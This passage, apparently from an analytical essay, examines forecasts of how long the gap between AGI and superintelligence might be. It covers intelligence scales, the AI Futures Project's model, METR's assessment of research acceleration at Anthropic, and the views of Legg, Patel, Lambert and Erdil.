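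Running more copies of an AI can't replace this kind of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency improvements, which supply more automated research labour, from capability improvements, which widen the range of tasks AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do take up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine its pace. Capability improvements alone leave too little automated labour to use the wider range. Sustained acceleration needs both, so a system's weak abilities matter even if millions of copies of it work on research.

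If AI can do all the work, progress may accelerate without further help from people. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort makes AI 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips can do 2.8 times as much research in the next round. Progress keeps accelerating as long as r stays above 1 and nothing else limits it.

People disagree about whether research skill can make up for a missing ability to learn. In a comment on Patel's June essay, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, argued that superhuman programmers would speed up the search for better algorithms and bring continual learning years earlier. Patel later replied that it was implausible for an automated researcher to find the algorithm for AGI without a child's basic learning abilities.

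Patel's reply is too strong. Engineers designed aeroplanes without being able to fly, and AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems without being able to learn from experience as people do. But researchers build up judgment over months of failed experiments, and a system that can't do this may be slow at the research needed to fix that limitation.

### Why IQ-type scales can't measure the distance

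In the model, the step from +6 to +7 is the same size as the step from 0 to +1. IQ-type scales don't justify this, because they only rank people. Test makers give the test to a large sample, put the results in order and assign scores that fit a bell curve, so someone with an IQ of 130 isn't 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

Above a certain score, such a scale has no people left to compare with. The best score in a sample of 2,000 is about 3.3 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 149. If all 8.2 billion people took the test, the best would score about 6.3, or an IQ of 195. Only about one person in 780 billion would score +7, the level mathematics reaches in the model when memory reaches 0.

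The model's threshold for superintelligence is also lower than it sounds. About one person in 32,000, or roughly 260,000 people worldwide, is above +4 on any given ability. Perhaps nobody is above +4 on every ability, but a system at that level wouldn't greatly exceed the best specialists in any of them. Setting the threshold just above the best living person would lengthen the gap between the two floors from four years to more than six.

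Standard deviations can work far outside the human range if the underlying unit doesn't depend on people. If men have an average height of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, an eight-metre tree is 89 standard deviations taller than the average man. This comparison is valid because a centimetre is the same length on a tree as on a man, but intelligence has no unit that is independent of people in this way.

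Without such a unit, two reasonable scales can rank everyone in the same order but give a machine very different scores. Suppose people solve an average of 10 puzzles an hour, with a standard deviation of 3, and a machine solves 1,000. The machine is 330 standard deviations above the average. Another tester might use the logarithm of the number of puzzles, reasoning that each doubling of speed is an equal improvement. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithms is 0.3, the machine is only about 15 standard deviations above a person who solves 10. Doubling the machine's speed to 2,000 adds another 333 standard deviations on the first scale and 2.3 on the second. A forecast that a machine will "gain 2 standard deviations a year" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

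Chess ratings avoid this problem because they depend on game results, and programs can play each other. A 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%, whether the players are beginners or machines. But a chess rating covers only one game, and most mental abilities have no comparable contest.

Combining abilities into one score adds another arbitrary choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if one formula for general intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible formula will give a very different one. They add that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially requires a single scale for its vertical axis. Their objection is decisive against reading much into the shape of such a curve, but weaker against forecasts of specific events, such as the dates when AI will match an average adult, and then beat the best specialists, at every task on a published list.

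## What forecasts of the gap assume

Most well-known AI forecasts give a date for one event, such as the arrival of AGI. The few that give an interval usually count from when AI can do some or all of the work of AI research. An uneven system might reach that point years before it matches people at everything else, so these intervals can differ greatly from the gap between AGI and superintelligence.

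### Why two dates don't make a gap

Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His forecast covers when the gap starts but not how long it lasts. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, forecasts the end of the gap in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He gives a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This end point depends on power rather than a full range of abilities, so an uneven system might reach it while people were still better at some things.

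Subtracting one median date from the other can give a very misleading gap, even when the same person forecasts both dates. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios.

| Chance | AGI arrives | Superintelligence arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| 35% | 2030 | 2045 | 15 years |
| 25% | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The median date is 2030 for AGI and 2041 for superintelligence, a difference of 11 years. Yet the forecaster thinks there is a 65% chance that the gap will be only one year.

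Forecasts of dates have also moved quickly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, updates its forecasts every few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

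Other forecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to distrust late dates for AGI, but a weaker reason to expect a short gap. If AI's strong abilities improve faster than expected and its weak ones don't, the gap between two floors stays the same.

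### Surveys and prediction sites

Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about the gap directly in a survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

This starting point is very demanding, since machines that had just reached it would already far outperform people at many tasks. Even so, most respondents thought a two-year gap unlikely. The survey predates modern language models, however, and it collected intuitions rather than calculations.

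Its successor shows how much such answers depend on wording. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines able to automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the first kind of machine should be able to do every occupation too. The 69-year difference probably reflects how people think about the two questions more than any expected delay.

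Prediction sites have a similar problem with definitions. The AI Futures Project cites combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold that gave AGI a 50% chance by 2030. Metaculus also has a question about the number of months between a "weakly general" AI and a superintelligent one. To count as weakly general, a system has to pass four tests, including a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A system with severe weaknesses could pass all four, so the interval includes the time needed to fix those weaknesses. The interval could be several years even if superintelligence followed quickly after every ability reached the human level.

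### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project gives the most detailed estimate of an interval, using a series of milestones instead of the term AGI.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Make all the company's human researchers obsolete |
| Top-Human-Expert-Dominating AI | Match or beat the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
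| Artificial Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Chess ratings show how demanding the last milestone, superintelligence, is. If the median professional is rated 2,500 and the world's best player 2,850, the gap between them is 350 points. Superintelligence at chess begins two such gaps above the best player, at 3,550. A program at that level would score about 98% against the best human player. The definition requires a lead of this kind in virtually every mental task, so it allows few weak abilities.

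The model works in three stages. The first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive, mainly by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, with adjustments for changes in computing power, staff and automation. The second covers "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The third covers the period after AI has taken over all of the research. The model simulates these stages many times with different assumptions.

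With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its developers, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. The second adjustment is large, so Lifland's final forecast depends almost as much on judgment as on the simulations.

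The speed of the last stage depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes a year. If each doubling takes 70% as long as the previous one, as in the project's earlier *AI 2027* model, five doublings take about 2.8 years, and any number of them would take less than 3.4. If each takes 20% longer than the previous one, five doublings take 7.4 years. The second pattern is the new model's median result when only research taste improves, although doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. In practice, more computing power would speed up the doublings in both cases.

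The model lets coding and research taste improve at different rates, but it has no separate values for abilities such as vision or long-term memory. It converts skill at AI research into general ability using a method its developers call "very rough". It therefore more or less assumes that the weakest abilities will improve as research skill improves, which is the main thing a forecast of the gap has to establish.

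Lifland's forecast interval starts with the Automated Coder, which is strong at coding but might be far below the human level in other ways. If expert-level AI comes between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, the time from expert-level AI to superintelligence must be shorter than the whole interval. Lifland's figures would then imply at least a 60% chance that this last step takes less than three years.

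### How much progress fits into a year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought estimate how much AI progress would speed up after AI had fully automated AI research. They give about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

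To calculate a gap from these figures, we also need an estimate of how many years of ordinary progress separate AGI from superintelligence. In the earlier example with two abilities, the floors were four years apart, so compressing four years of progress into one would cut the gap to one year. If the slowest ability needed 30 years of ordinary progress, an intelligence explosion that covered ten of them would still leave 20.

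According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on trends in the resources AI needs to reach a given performance, and express improvements as a number of parallel workers. That unit is sensible for measuring research labour but poor for measuring uneven abilities, because a million workers who all forget yesterday's experiment have the same weakness as one. Lifland and colleagues cite a simpler model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if improvements in software can sustain the acceleration without more computing power.

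The main forecasts of an interval therefore measure different things.

| Forecast | Start | End | Method | Treatment of uneven abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Vastly better at all tasks | Survey | Requires a high floor at the start |
| Metaculus | AI passes four tests | A superintelligent AI | Pooled forecasts | Allows large weaknesses at the start |
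| AI Futures Project | AI replaces a company's coders | Far above the best people at virtually everything | Simulation | Separates coding from research taste and converts roughly to the rest |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI automates all AI research | A number of years' progress | Growth model | Uses one measure of progress |
| Shane Legg | AI does what most people typically can | AI matches exceptional human achievements | Judgment | Requires a typical level first and an exceptional one later |

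### Are uneven systems already speeding up research?

All the forecasts of fast progress assume that strength in coding and research can speed up AI development before a system is good at everything. The best evidence for this comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

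Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts Anthropic's progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace. The estimate is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

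METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. AI alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

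Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence also depends partly on models that only Anthropic's staff can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

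A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. Progress comes from more training compute and better software. If the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If software normally contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

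Better software in turn needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine as a geometric mean, so a threefold improvement without extra experiments needs 3² = 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, and after allowing for this Cotra estimates about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and the calculation depends heavily on assuming a geometric mean.

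If labour and experiments instead counted equally and combined as a harmonic mean, software research could never go more than twice as fast without more experiments. That is slightly too slow to explain METR's central estimate, which is therefore some evidence against such a strict bottleneck. The lower end of METR's range is compatible with it.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra observes that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. However, METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks into a single scale. A model can score higher on that scale by improving at mathematics and programming while its memory stays the same.

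In the example with two abilities, faster progress shortens the gap between the floors only if it includes progress in memory, the weaker one. METR's result is good evidence that a system can speed up research before it is an AGI, but we can't tell from it whether the weakest abilities are improving faster too.

### How quickly AI crosses the human range

Another way to estimate the gap is to look at how long AI took to go from ordinary to outstanding human performance at particular tasks. In cases collected by AI Impacts, computers took 38 years to go from amateur to champion level at English draughts. They took about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one at classifying photographs in the ImageNet collection.

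The AI Futures Project uses this kind of history to estimate how quickly AI will improve at research taste. That is better than choosing a number without data, but research taste may not resemble the tasks in the sample. Draughts, for example, has fixed rules and a clear winner, while the effects of choosing a research direction may take months to appear and depend on experiments that someone else has to run.

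The range of human ability also differs between tasks. A trained person is only somewhat better than an untrained one at naming the objects in photographs, while a chess champion beats a beginner almost every time. AI may therefore cross the human range faster on some tasks simply because the range is narrower. Researchers took up draughts and object recognition because success was easy to measure, so progress on them may be faster than on tasks with no agreed score.

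*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, presents related data on how long AI took to reach human-level performance on benchmarks after their release. AI took until 2015 to reach that level on a benchmark from 1998, and much less time on later ones. These times seem to show that AI is catching up with people ever faster, but they end when AI reaches the human level, which is where the gap begins. Researchers also tend to design new benchmarks that the latest models can nearly do, so a short time may partly reflect a high starting score.

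A typical crossing time for single tasks will usually underestimate the time for a whole profile, because a superintelligence has to finish crossing in virtually every task. Suppose each of ten abilities has an 80% chance of becoming superhuman within five years of AGI. The chance that all ten do is about 11% (0.8¹⁰) if they are independent, and 80% if one common cause drives them all. The general factor in AI benchmarks suggests that the true chance is somewhere between these, but the factor comes from tasks that many models can already do, so it is least informative about the slowest abilities.

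The historical times also reflect research done by people. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a crossing that would have taken 30 years might take three. Single tasks are therefore more useful for showing how much speeds vary than for predicting how long a crossing will take.

### Legg, Patel and Erdil

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, separates the milestones more clearly than most forecasters. In the interview that The Decoder describes, he gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028. He placed superintelligence beyond "full AGI", which could do things such as develop a new scientific theory or compose a symphony. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports a higher provisional estimate in November, but only for minimal AGI. If Legg still expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, minimal AGI in 2027 would mean full AGI between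 2030 and 2033, with superintelligence later still.

Dwarkesh Patel's forecast has changed much more. At the start of 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel thinks automated research will then fit so much progress into a year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

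Patel's main new evidence was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. AI systems solved famous problems by combining ideas from different fields with great persistence, and Patel thinks the same qualities are valuable in AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence these systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where a company wants a training method that works, even without a new theory.

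Patel's reply is partly right, because an AI company can measure whether a new method produces a better model. But a computer can check many proofs with little computing power, while testing a training method at full size takes a great deal. Success in mathematics is also no evidence that an automated researcher will be good at choosing which few full-size tests to run.

Patel reports other signs that AI already does much of the work. Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. In one summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day. These figures show how much companies use AI, but they measure its contribution less directly than METR did.

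In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work, but Patel's forecast has changed. In 2025, Patel thought it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. The new forecast seems to require something close to that, with AI systems using their skill at AI research to remove the weaknesses that keep them out of other jobs.

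In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts the first half of this forecast but doubts the second. He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large AI systems within a few years. He thinks this would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models dramatically different in nature. On this view, one of the models' strongest abilities keeps improving, while their weakest may hardly improve.

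Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is sceptical for a different reason. He thinks the evidence is too weak for a "software-only singularity", a long-lasting feedback loop in which AI keeps finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data. This is his main disagreement with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion hosted by Patel. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

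Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but full automation is a different milestone from superintelligence. Automating every job would presumably include physical work, and a system could outperform every expert at intellectual work before robots could do every job. The 2040 date therefore doesn't show that Erdil and Kokotajlo are more than ten years apart. Their forecasts can be compared directly on only one event, which one put at 20% and the other at over 50%, and both men agreed that this is not a huge difference.

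### Two comparisons under common definitions

Patel uses "superintelligence" for AI that matches the best experts in every field. The AI Futures Project calls that expert-level AI and uses "superintelligence" for AI well beyond it, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Their forecasts can be compared over the period between AI matching the best AI researchers and AI matching the best experts at virtually everything.

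| | Matches the best AI researchers | Matches the best experts at virtually everything |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Probably in 2027 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | Within a couple of years, possibly within months | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |

On these definitions, Patel and Lifland and colleagues both expect an interval of roughly two years at most, and Lifland and colleagues see a substantial chance that it will be less than one. Patel expects slightly later dates, but both forecasts assume that research skill will quickly improve AI's other abilities. Their agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both rely on METR's assessment of one company.

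Legg and the AI Futures Project disagree more than their similar dates, around 2028, suggest. Legg's "full AGI" is close to the project's expert-level AI, since both must match exceptional people across the range of mental tasks. Even if minimal AGI arrived in December 2026, Legg's shortest interval between minimal and full AGI, three years, would put full AGI at the end of 2029. Lifland and colleagues give expert-level AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving at least two years before that.

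Their probabilities show the same disagreement. Any expert-level AI would also be a minimal AGI. So if Legg's 65% for minimal AGI before 2028 and a 50% probability of expert-level AI by then were both right, expert-level AI would already have arrived in 77% of the cases where minimal AGI had (50 / 65). With Legg's interval of three to six years, it would have arrived in almost none of them. Legg gave that interval before METR's assessment and may have shortened it since. If not, changing the definitions can't remove the disagreement.

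Neither comparison reaches superintelligence in the strict sense. Legg's published interval ends at full AGI, Patel's ends at expert-level AI, and only the AI Futures Project estimates the last step to superintelligence. Its estimate depends on software improvements sustaining the acceleration for long enough, which Erdil doubts, and on better AI research raising every other ability, which Lambert doubts. METR's assessment is more relevant to Erdil's doubt than to Lambert's. To test Lambert's doubt, researchers would have to measure abilities such as long-term memory and learning on the job in successive models and see whether these have begun to improve faster too.
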